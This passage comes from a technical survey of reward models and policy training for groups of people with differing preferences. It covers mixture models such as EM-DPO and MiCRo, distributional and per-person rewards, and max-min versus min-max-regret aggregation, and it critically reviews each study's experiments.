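Chidambaram and colleagues used EM-DPO in the personality experiments to train a language model for each hidden group. EM-DPO needs no separate reward model, because the formula for the best policy under a penalty implies that a trained model $\pi_k$ has an implicit reward of $\lambda \log(\pi_k(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$, up to a constant for each prompt. EM-DPO uses these rewards to calculate the probability that each annotator belongs to each group. It then trains every model with DPO on all the comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to that model's group.

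To test it, they simulated users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 questions, with each answer drawn at random from the distribution of answers in their country. For example, a simulated Mexican had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers. The program had no information about the users' countries. The first number in the table is the average margin by which the model's implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer. The second is the share of comparisons the model predicted correctly.

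| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.61, 68.1% | 1.14, 73.2% | 1.19, 75.4% | 1.19, 75.4% |
| Users grouped by the text they preferred | 0.75, 70.2% | 1.23, 71.8% | 1.31, 74.7% | 1.16, 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 0.85, 71.0% | 1.47, 71.5% | 1.56, 74.7% | 1.62, 76.7% |
| Correct country labels | 0.73, 70.3% | 1.30, 74.0% | 1.23, 73.8% | 1.18, 77.9% |

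EM-DPO had the largest margins in every country, but its average accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for the single model. It was more accurate than the single model for Pakistan and for Britain, the smallest group, and less accurate for the other two countries. A larger margin without better accuracy mainly means that the model is more confident.

Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO had larger margins than the correctly labelled models because it found structure within countries. That seems unlikely to me, since the simulated users in a country all drew their answers from the same distribution. Repeated rounds of training may have increased the margins instead. The scoring also helped EM-DPO, because each country's result came from whichever model had the largest margin for that country, and EM-DPO had four models to choose from, while the method that grouped users by text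 had only two.

The test left little room for improvement, since average accuracy was only 74.0% even with correct labels and plenty of data. Either the four countries mostly agree on which answers to prefer, or the simulated answers are too random for better models to show an advantage.

### MiCRo: mixtures that depend on the prompt

EM-DPO needs to know which answers came from the same person if it is to sort people reliably. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, instead fit a mixture to comparisons with no such record, and let the shares depend on the prompt $x$:

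$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sum_k f_k(x)\, \sigma\big(R_k(x,a) - R_k(x,b)\big).$$

One network outputs the shares $f_k(x)$, and the rewards are linear functions of the output of an existing reward model. A penalty makes it less likely that one reward gets nearly all the weight.

Shen and colleagues motivate this with a proof that a single Bradley–Terry model has an unavoidable error when groups differ. In the courier example, the error comes from not having each customer's type. On comparisons of fast with normal, the pooled reward has a log loss of 0.65, while a program given the type could reach 0.37. A mixture without the type still has to predict that 65% prefer fast, so it does no better than the pooled reward on this pair. To do better, it needs information about who is asking or what they want.

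In a second stage, MiCRo therefore receives a description of what the user wants, such as a humorous answer, and learns from 50 labelled examples per criterion how to adjust the shares. For each example, it multiplies the share of reward $k$ by $\exp(-L_k/\tau)$, where $L_k$ is that reward's log loss on the example, and rescales the shares to sum to 1. With $\tau = 1$, this is step 2 of expectation–maximisation. The network then learns to predict the adjusted shares from the description.

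The tests used HelpSteer2, which has ratings on five criteria, and RPR, which has ratings on nine. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings on each criterion into comparisons and mixed the comparisons together for training. They also applied HyRe, an existing method that reweights an ensemble using 16 labelled test examples per criterion, to an ordinary ensemble and to MiCRo's mixture.

| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
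|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed shares | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| Ensemble, adjusted with HyRe | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| MiCRo's mixture, adjusted with HyRe | 78.8% | 89.7% |
| MiCRo with descriptions | 78.3% | 82.2% |

The two HyRe rows compare an ensemble and a mixture directly. Adjusting an ensemble helps little if its members have all learned nearly the same reward. In the divided town, no weighted average of models that all give values near 0.63 would give 2 or −2. The rewards in a mixture differ enough for the adjustment to matter.

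The large gain over a single reward on RPR is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed, so the single reward was trained on contradictory answers. It scored the more scientifically rigorous answer higher only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When they trained on a large general dataset instead and tested on RPR, the single reward scored 80.0% and MiCRo 81.1%. The rewards in these tests correspond to criteria, such as clarity or humour, not to groups of people. Shen and colleagues warn that a mixture trained without supervision may include a reward for harmful answers, and suggest checking each reward against safety datasets and removing any that fail.

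### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type never worsens the best possible fit to the training data, so we can't choose the number of types by fit alone. One remedy is the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood for each additional parameter. For the ten courier customers, the log-likelihood is −32.1 with one type and −24.4 with two, a gain of 7.7. The second type adds two parameters, a weight and a share, and the penalty for both is 2.3 if we count ten customers or 3.9 if we count 50 answers. Two types are therefore better than one under either count. A third type would not improve the fit.

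For neural models, researchers usually choose the number of types by testing several values on held-out data. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four types for both their datasets because margins peaked there or rose only slightly afterwards, though accuracy showed no trend. One dataset came from the personality experiment, which had three personalities, so the procedure got the number wrong in the only case with clearly defined types. The procedure also used validation data from each known group, which a company looking for hidden groups would not have.

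A mixture can perform poorly if it has the wrong number of reward types. When Bighashdel and colleagues varied the true number from one to six, mixtures fixed at two or five types usually performed worse than ones that inferred the number. Inferring the number still requires choosing $\alpha$. In their tests, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while lower values produced too few types and higher values too many. Under the prior, the expected number of types also grows with the number of demonstrations. With $\alpha = 1$, it is about 4.5 for 48 demonstrations and 7.5 for 1,000, regardless of what the demonstrations contain.

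MiCRo was less sensitive to the number of rewards, and its performance stayed fairly stable once it had enough of them. An unnecessary reward does little harm if the program can give it a small share, but interpreting that reward as a group of people would be a mistake.

### Bad starting points and rival mixtures

No round of expectation–maximisation makes the fit worse, but the algorithm can stop at a poor solution. If the company starts both courier types at the same weight, every customer is equally likely to belong to either. Both types then get the pooled weight of 0.66, and no further round separates them. EM-DPO would have the same problem if it started from identical copies of one language model, so Chidambaram and colleagues first group users with a standard clustering algorithm. They still list sensitivity to the starting point as a limitation.

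Snoswell and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters. They simulated demonstrators who crossed a grid and each preferred one of three kinds of ground. Their method, LiMIIRL, first clusters demonstrations by their features and fits a reward to each cluster, and then runs expectation–maximisation. They score a mixture by the average return people would lose, after matching learned rewards to true ones in the way that makes this loss smallest. For example, if a company put 60% of the divided town's customers in the type with weight 2 when the true share was 70%, one customer in ten would get a slow courier instead of a fast one and lose 4, so the score would be 0.4.

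| Start | Negative log-likelihood | Grouping error | Return lost | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 | 17.2 |
| Clustering first | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 | 3.4 |
| Correct labels | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 | – |

Lower is better in every column. The figures are averages over 100 random grids, and the differences in likelihood are within the margin of error. A developer could not have told from the fit alone which mixture would serve people worse. Clustering first did about as well as knowing the correct groups, but the researchers had made the groups easy to separate. With the taxi data, clustering first led to much the same mixtures as a random start, although the better of its two versions cut training time by about two thirds.

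Even a perfect fit from a good start can be wrong if the data do not identify the mixture. Suppose each customer in the divided town compares fast with normal only once. If the company starts with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 and equal shares, expectation–maximisation stops after one round with 54% of customers at a weight of 1.13 and 46% at 0.13. Both weights are positive, so in this mixture nobody wants a slower courier. If the company starts with weights of 2 and −2, the procedure stops with 62% at 2.63 and 38% at −1.37. Both mixtures match the data exactly, predicting that 65.2% of customers prefer fast, and they differ only because the company started with different weights.

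Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, accept this ambiguity because they want only to predict a population's answers. They prompt a language model to play many characters, then weight the characters so that their combined answers match those in a survey. They note that more than one weighted set of characters may match the same population. On 14 waves of an American survey, the combination predicted answers to held-out questions with an average squared error of 0.014, although the characters do not correspond to any real group. A company could use such a mixture to forecast the results of its next customer survey, but not to decide how many customers should get a slow courier.

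### Mixtures fitted to both kinds of data

Few methods seem to fit a mixture to both demonstrations and people's comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues assume one reward, as do the other joint methods described so far. The closest example, another method in Islam's dissertation, learns from demonstrations whose rewards change over time and adds a Bradley–Terry term that compares successful decisions with failed ones from tutoring and medical records. But the method constructs these comparisons from outcomes, so they don't show what different people prefer.

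The formula for $\gamma_{ik}$ would need little change, since the product can include both a person's demonstrations and their comparisons. Suppose a customer in the divided town demonstrates a slow run and then prefers fast to normal in a comparison. With both rationality coefficients at 1, the probability that the customer belongs to the type that wants a slow courier is 76%. If steering is difficult and the coefficient for demonstrations is only 0.5, the probability falls to 30%. A wrong coefficient could therefore put many people in the wrong type, and these errors would carry over into both rewards.

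The data are probably a bigger obstacle. The calculation requires a record of which demonstrations and comparisons came from the same person, and developers often collect the two from different people. In that case, developers could still assume that both groups contain the same types of people, and estimate each type's share separately in each group. If 90% of a company's demonstrators wanted speed but only 70% of the customers who made comparisons did, a single set of shares would be wrong for at least one group.

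## Reward distributions and individual rewards

A mixture sorts people into a limited number of types, but their preferences may vary continuously. Some methods therefore describe how much people's scores for each option vary, without using types. Others give each person a separate reward built from parts that everyone shares.

### A spread of scores for each option

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed after showing that a pooled reward ranks by Borda count, replaces each option's single score with a distribution of scores across people. In the mean-and-variance version, a neural network outputs a mean $m(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$ for each option. If the scores are normal and independent,

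$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{m(a) - m(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative normal distribution. The loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability.

The categorical version assigns each option a probability distribution over several evenly spaced scores. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is the chance that a score drawn for $a$ exceeds one drawn for $b$, with ties counting as half. If a fast run scores 2 with probability 0.7 and −2 otherwise, and a normal run always scores 0, the model predicts that 70% of people prefer the fast run. The loss depends only on which score is higher, so the even spacing is a convention that we can't test with the data.

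Unlike the spread of an ensemble, these distributions need not narrow as data accumulate. To detect hidden disagreement across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[m(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[m(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]},$$

the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between options. A low value suggests that something missing from the data, such as who answered, affects the scores.

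They tested this on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The categorical model followed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Neither model received information about which instruction the annotators had followed.

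The researchers also collected pairs of safe and unsafe answers to prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. They measured how often each reward model scored the unsafe answer higher and, for harmless prompts, how often it scored the more helpful answer higher.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers unsafe answer | Picks more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
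| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rank answers by the bottom 1% of their score distribution, which penalises answers that score well by one standard and badly by the other. Without this penalty, both distributional models did worse than the single-score model, so all of the safety gain comes from the penalty. The disagreement was between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different wishes.

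The cancellation problem also affects this method when it is applied to people. The standard deviation of customers' returns from a fast run is 1.0 in the lukewarm town, 1.8 in the divided town and 4.0 in the polarised town. But anonymous comparisons are identical in all three towns, so the method reports the same spread for each. It also treats the scores of two options as independent, although everyone in the divided town who likes fast runs dislikes slow ones. At best, the company can learn from the method that customers disagree about fast runs, but not which customers want them.

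### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, raise a further objection, which applies even if scores really are normal and independent. Comparisons do not fix both the mean and the spread, because two changes leave every choice probability the same:

- **Shift:** adding a constant to every mean.
- **Joint scaling:** multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number.

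A shift cancels here as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, and a scaling cancels between numerator and denominator.

These two changes do not affect $r^2$ or the ranking of options, even a cautious ranking. However, Fang and colleagues state them for a constant that is the same for all prompts. The constants could also differ from prompt to prompt, which would make both $r^2$ and comparisons of spread between prompts unreliable.

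When there are few options, comparisons constrain the reward distribution even less. In the divided town, the mean-and-variance model can match all three comparisons exactly by giving fast scores 2.7 times the spread of slow scores, or the reverse, even though the true spreads are equal.

Their remedy is to add *anchor labels*, which record whether a single response exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$, much like rating it bad, acceptable or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding each threshold, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

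$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad m = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are −1 and 1. If 84% of people rate a run at least acceptable and 50% rate it good, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If 98% rate it at least acceptable and 50% rate it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 1. A single threshold would not determine both the mean and the standard deviation, because it gives only one equation.

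Anchors from customers would distinguish some of the towns. In the divided town, 70% would rate a fast run good and 30% bad, while in the lukewarm town 40% would rate it good and 60% acceptable. But ratings in the polarised town would be the same as in the divided one. In both, $z_1 = z_2$ and the formula divides by zero, because a normal curve can't describe a population split into two groups. The method also assumes that "good" means the same thing to everyone.

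Fang and colleagues used four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. The training loss combined anchor labels with comparisons, which were recorded as the share of annotators who preferred each answer. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for the standard Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model without anchors, and 78.4% to 82.1% with anchors. After training on HelpSteer3, the corresponding figures were 79.4%, 78.7%, and 79.9% to 83.8%. Gains on a second benchmark, PPE-P, were smaller and less consistent. After training on MultiPref, one anchored version scored 58.2%, below the standard model's 59.3%.

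Anchored models were also more robust when the researchers trained a language model against them, while the version without anchors was soon exploited through reward hacking. With a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, training on half of the anchor labels still beat nearly all the baselines.

But the anchors came from a model's scores rather than from a group of people. An existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored each response, and the researchers cut the scores at two quantiles. The anchored models therefore also learned from a capable model's quality scores, which the baselines did not have, and this may explain much of the anchored models' higher accuracy. A single model's score for a response also contains no direct information about how much people disagree over it.

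### One reward per person from shared features

Learning each person's reward from scratch would take too many answers, even if the records show who gave each one. Several methods therefore assume that person $h$ has the reward

$$R_h(x,y) = w_h \cdot \phi(x,y),$$

where everyone shares the features $\phi$ and only the weights $w_h$ are personal. The courier's reward already has this form. For language models, the program has to learn the features from many people's comparisons.

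Sharing helps because most of what a reward model has to learn is the same for everyone. A table of log-odds for 1,000 people and 10,000 pairs of answers has 10 million entries. If five features explain the table, 55,000 numbers are enough to describe it, five for each person and five for each pair. A new person adds only five unknowns. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) freeze the learned features and fit only the new person's weights.

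Other versions differ in where the features come from and which weights they allow. *FaST* (2025) uses a language model to score responses on features it has discovered, so it only has to learn each user's weights. *LoRe* (2025) learns a set of base rewards and requires each person's weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. A courier program with a single base reward for speed therefore could not represent someone who wants slowness unless it also learned a base reward for slowness.

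The features are not identifiable. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out that any invertible mixing of the features, with a matching change to the weights, gives the same rewards. For example, a customer with weights (1, 2) on speed and clearance has the same rewards as one with weights (1.5, −0.5) on speed plus clearance and speed minus clearance. This does not affect predictions, but it means a developer can't assume a learned weight measures "concern for safety" or any other named trait.

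Shenfeld and colleagues estimate a new user's weights from 10 to 20 questions. Their program, PReF, finds the combination of features whose weight is most uncertain, then generates two responses that differ in that combination. With users simulated by language models, it began to outperform a standard reward model after the user had answered five questions. In 2025, real users preferred its personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. That is a worthwhile gain over the 50% expected from no improvement, although the default responses were not personalised.

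Sharing features reduces the number of unknowns but does not make each answer more informative. Even if pace were the only feature, 20 comparisons of fast with normal would leave a standard error of about 0.5 on a weight of 1. PReF pulls uncertain weights towards zero, which treats a new user as indifferent. Pulling them towards the population average would probably work better for users who have given very few answers. Liu and colleagues describe a model that predicts a person's weights from background information, giving a starting estimate before the first answer. That estimate will be wrong for people who differ from others with the same background.

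Barreto and colleagues also study whether a developer should recruit more people or ask each one more questions. With $m$ people and $n$ answers from each, the main part of their bound on the gap between training error and true error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a person's loss across questions, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss between people. Collecting more answers per person reduces only the contribution of $V_{\text{within}}$ to the bound. If the two variances are equal, collecting 100 answers per person instead of one reduces this part of the bound by 29%, while recruiting ten times as many people reduces it by 68%.

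For a fixed number of answers, the bound is smallest when each sampled person gives one answer. This would be misleading as advice for learning individual rewards, since single answers could not even distinguish the divided town from the lukewarm one. The bound concerns how well training error predicts error on new people, not whether each person's reward can be learned from the data. In the language-model experiments, the advantage over a single reward grew with the number of people and with how much they disagreed.

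### People unlike anyone in the training data

Shared features can represent someone who combines familiar concerns in a new way, but not someone with a new concern. Suppose the courier learned its features from customers who disagreed only about speed and clearance. A new customer with a sleeping baby wants quiet deliveries. If slower runs are usually quieter, the courier will infer that this customer wants slow deliveries, and it may approach the house slowly with its warning beeper on.

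Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study people who care about familiar things but weigh them in unfamiliar ways. Their transformer reads a few of a person's choices and predicts the next one without further training. They prove that a simplified transformer can remain wrong about an unfamiliar person even with unlimited examples.

The simplified transformer averages a person's choices and multiplies the result by a number fixed in training. In the courier example, customers compare fast with normal, and their answers are coded as 1 and −1, so the average for a customer with weight $w$ is $\tanh(w/2)$. If every customer in training has a weight of 1, the average is 0.46 and the multiplier that recovers the weight is 2.16. A customer with a weight of 4 has an average of 0.96, so the transformer estimates a weight of only 2.1. This error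 arises because the average flattens out as preferences get stronger, and a fixed multiplier can't correct for this across all customers.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers, but their proof shows a limit of the simplified transformer, not of comparisons. In their model, if the features vary enough, each set of weights gives a different average, so unlimited choices determine the weights and logistic regression would find them.

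Their solution is to record response times, which Echenique and colleagues also proposed for finding a population's average preference. In a standard model of decision-making, people take longer to choose between options with similar rewards, and the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly twice the difference in reward. This relationship is linear, with the same multiplier for everyone. But both averages must come from repeated answers to the same question. Sun and colleagues get these answers by assuming that several people share the new reward, which is awkward for a method meant to adapt to one unfamiliar person.

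In simulations, response times raised the simplified transformer's accuracy on unfamiliar people from 78.3% to 89.1%, but lowered it on familiar kinds of people from 93.6% to 87.8%. The researchers also used real choices by 42 people, who each answered 60 to 200 questions about which of two food lotteries they preferred. A small GPT-2 model predicted the choices as follows:

| People and data | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
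|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, choices only | 60.6% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| Familiar, with response times | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Unfamiliar, choices only | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Unfamiliar, with response times | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

The data come from real people, which is rare in this literature, and response times helped in every column. The test is easier than it looks, because the features were each person's own earlier ratings of every food, from −10 to 10. The input therefore contained much of what made a person unusual before the model was given any choices.

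### Few labels or many

In robotics, there is a practical limit on the number of policies, because someone may have to validate each one before it reaches users. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered exoskeletons, which are regulated medical devices in the United States. Its method, PREC, learns a few representative rewards and trains one policy for each.

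PREC first trains a shared encoder on everyone's recorded movements to predict how the robot's state will change. This training uses no preference labels, so mistaken labels can't distort the encoder. PREC then freezes the encoder and fits a small reward network, or decoder, for each cluster of users, using a form of expectation–maximisation that places each user wholly in one cluster. Each decoder also learns from users outside its cluster, at 5% of the normal weight, so that decoders for small clusters don't overfit.

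The researchers tested PREC with 30 simulated users on four simulated walking robots. The users labelled single clips as good or bad instead of comparing clips, with 50 labels each on two robots and 100 each on the other two. Baselines included one reward for everyone, a separate reward for each user, and two methods that learn a numerical profile of each user. With three or five clusters, PREC gave the highest average satisfaction and the highest satisfaction among the worst-off 30% of users. Its lead largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

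For a developer, the most useful result is that grouping people helps when each person provides few labels, but the advantage fades once there are enough labels to learn each person's reward separately. On one robot, Hopper, PREC was far ahead of both separate rewards and a single reward with 10 to 50 labels per user. With 500 labels, separate rewards had the highest average satisfaction.

The exact crossover point may be different for real users. Each simulated user put positive or zero weights on the same three qualities, including stability and energy efficiency, so no two wanted exactly opposite things. They also all used the same score threshold for calling a clip good, which real people would not do.

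### When a policy cannot follow an accurate reward

Learning an accurate reward for each person does not guarantee good behaviour for all of them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, fit a separate reward model to each user's comparisons and find that some rewards are much harder to optimise than others. For example, a robot that starts out barely moving gets almost no useful signal from the reward of a user who wants it to sprint.

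Their method, CurriPO, uses easily satisfied users as stepping stones:

1. Train a policy on one user's reward and save it.
2. Score every saved policy with every user's reward.
3. Among users whom some saved policy already serves moderately well, pick the one served worst.
4. Start from the saved policy that this user's reward ranks highest, and train it further on that reward.
5. Repeat, then give each user the saved policy that their own reward ranks highest.

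The researchers tested it with 12 and 100 simulated users, each of whom wanted a robot to move at a particular speed, in some tests with a particular energy use or height as well. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for 100 users with error-free answers:

| Robot and preference | Best baseline | CurriPO |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, speed | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Half Cheetah, speed and energy | 0.23 | 0.32 |
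| Hopper, speed | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Across all tests, including ones with noisy answers, CurriPO scored 1.2 to 2.1 times as high as the best baseline. It trained policies for 100 users in 1.6 hours, while the baselines took 22 to 48 hours. For the fastest target speed, ordinary training stayed at a satisfaction of 0.001 even with a much larger budget, while CurriPO reached 0.45.

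The main baseline used the same reward models, so the gain over it comes from better training of the policies. Kim and Choi trained each reward model until it predicted at least 90% of held-out choices correctly, but they do not state how many comparisons that took. A separate reward model trained on only 20 answers from each real user would probably be much less accurate. CurriPO could in principle start from rewards built on shared features instead, but its last step uses each user's reward to pick their policy, so an error in that reward could still give the user the wrong policy.

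## Choosing one behaviour from several rewards

A company can't always give each customer a separate policy. It may not know who placed an order, or a council may require every courier on its pavements to behave the same way. The company must then choose one policy for everyone. Even if it has learned each customer type's reward, it still needs a rule for trading one type's return against another's.

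### Three rules

Write $J_k(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward of type $k$, and $\alpha_k$ for that type's share of the population. Three common rules are:

- **Average:** maximise $\sum_k \alpha_k J_k(\pi)$.
- **Max-min:** maximise $\min_k J_k(\pi)$, the return of the worst-off type.
- **Min-max regret:** minimise $\max_k \big[J_k(\pi_k^*) - J_k(\pi)\big]$, where $\pi_k^*$ is the best policy for type $k$ alone. The bracket is the type's *regret*, or what it loses by sharing a policy.

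In the divided town, 70% of customers put a weight of 2 on pace and 30% put a weight of −2. Suppose the second type also resents the delivery fee, so every run is worth 5 less to them, whatever its pace.

| Pace | Return, 70% type | Return, 30% type | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | −2 | −3 | −2.3 | −3 | 4 |
| Normal | 0 | −5 | −1.5 | −5 | 2 |
| Fast | 2 | −7 | −0.7 | −7 | 4 |

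Maximising the average selects the fast pace, max-min selects slow, and min-max regret selects normal. Max-min gives the second type its preferred pace because that type is worse off at every pace. The fee does not affect min-max regret, since it is the same at every pace, and the result is a compromise between the two types.

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) contrast optimising the average with protecting minorities. They cite the economist John Harsanyi, who defended a sum of everyone's utilities, and the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off.

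### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the max-min rule to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first sort annotators into groups, using a version of expectation–maximisation that assigns each person to exactly one group, and fit a reward to each group. They then repeatedly find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and update the policy to increase that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

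They motivate the method with an impossibility result for a single reward. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the policy trained on a pooled reward falls short of the best policy for type $k$ by at least

$$C\,\frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \alpha_k)}{\lambda^2},$$

where $C$ depends on the features and the policy. With two types, $\epsilon$ is the distance between the types' answer probabilities. The bound is therefore larger for small groups with unusual preferences.

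But the theorem compares the shared policy with one made for type $k$ alone. If two types want different things, every shared policy, including the max-min policy, falls short for at least one of them. The result therefore shows that one policy can't be ideal for everyone, but not that max-min is better than pooling.

The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews, and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Training on the single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case. The majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review suited everyone.

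In the larger experiment, which used Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated annotators from pairs of groups with different preferences. As the ratio of the groups rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70.4% to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

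| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Max-min did 10 to 15 points better for the minority than the 10:1 single reward. However, it learned its two rewards from groups of equal size, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison, and most gaps there are three points or less. With 50 test prompts, the standard error of each figure is about seven points. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test a policy trained on the average of the two separate rewards, so the gains could come from learning separate rewards rather than from the max-min rule.

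### The argument for weighted sums

No comparison of paces could have revealed the second type's resentment of the fee, because adding a constant to all of a person's returns leaves their choices unchanged. The company would see the same data if the constant were 0 or +5, but max-min would give different answers:

| Constant added to the 30% type's returns | Average | Max-min | Min-max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
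| −5 | Fast | Slow | Normal |
| 0 | Fast | Normal | Normal |
| +5 | Fast | Fast | Normal |

Shirali and colleagues turn this into a general argument that only affine rules, meaning weighted sums plus a constant, are well defined. Let $r$ be the list of the types' rewards for one response, and let a rule $f$ turn this list into a single score. The argument goes as follows:

1. Adding a separate constant to each type's rewards changes none of the data. Write $c$ for the list of constants.
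2. The result must not depend on $c$, so $f(r + c) - f(r' + c)$ must be the same for every $c$.
3. Setting $c = -r'$ gives $f(r) - f(r') = f(r - r') - f(0)$.
4. Apart from the constant $f(0)$, the rule is therefore additive. If it is also continuous, it must have the form $f(r) = a + \sum_k w_k r_k$.

Their proposition requires only that the constants not affect the *ranking* of responses, which is slightly too weak for step 2. The exponential of a weighted sum also gives the same ranking whatever the constants are, but it isn't affine. Step 2 does follow if the constants must not affect the trained policy either, because training with a penalty depends on the differences between scores as well as their order.

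The theorem also rules out Nash welfare, the product of people's rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but for one person from each half, the product is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. If we add 2 to all the rewards of the people in the second half, the products become 8 and 9, so the second response now ranks higher.

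### How far the argument reaches

Comparisons and ordinary demonstrations don't reveal the constants, but a company could collect other data to determine them or set them by convention, for example by treating receiving no delivery as worth zero to every customer. Max-min would then have a definite answer, though perhaps not an attractive one. A customer who desperately needs a parcel gains a lot from any delivery, so they would count as well off and the pace they want would get little weight.

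A rule that depends on the constants is hard to defend if they remain unknown. MaxMin-RLHF has this problem. It finds the worst-off group by comparing the levels of separately trained reward models, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine those levels, so which group counts as worst off could depend on accidents of training.

The most debatable premise is that a response's score depends only on people's rewards for that response. Min-max regret breaks it, because regret also depends on each type's best alternative. The constants then cancel:

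$$\big(J_k(\pi_k^*) + c_k\big) - \big(J_k(\pi) + c_k\big) = J_k(\pi_k^*) - J_k(\pi).$$

Min-max regret therefore gives the same answer whatever the constants are, and the theorem does not apply to it. Shirali and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to Borda count for the same reason.

Under this rule, an option that isn't chosen can still affect which one is. Suppose the courier gets a new gear with a pace of 3. The 70% type could now have a return of 6, so its regret from the normal pace rises from 2 to 6. The largest regrets become 8 for slow, 6 for normal, 4 for fast and 8 for the new gear, so the rule switches from normal to fast. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether people have a claim to the best they could have had.

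Even where the theorem applies, it does not single out the average, because giving all the weight to one type is also affine. Shirali and colleagues regard equal weight per person as the natural choice, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Min-max regret with language models

Chidambaram and colleagues use min-max regret to combine the language models that EM-DPO trains for each hidden group into one. Solving the problem exactly would require keeping every group's model in memory and constantly generating new answers, so they use an approximation:

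1. Start with equal weights on the groups.
2. Train one model with DPO on everyone's comparisons, counting each annotator according to the weights of the groups they probably belong to.
3. Measure each group's regret, and give more weight to groups with more regret.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

They count negative regret as zero. Regret can be negative because each group's own model is also penalised for leaving the starting model. For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and a starting policy that picks paces at random, the courier trained for the 70% type earns 1.70 on average. A courier that always goes fast earns 2, so the 70% type's regret would be −0.30.

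These are the regrets of the four groups that EM-DPO found in each dataset:

| Dataset and group | Min-max regret | One model trained on everyone | A group's model picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls, group 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| Opinion polls, group 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
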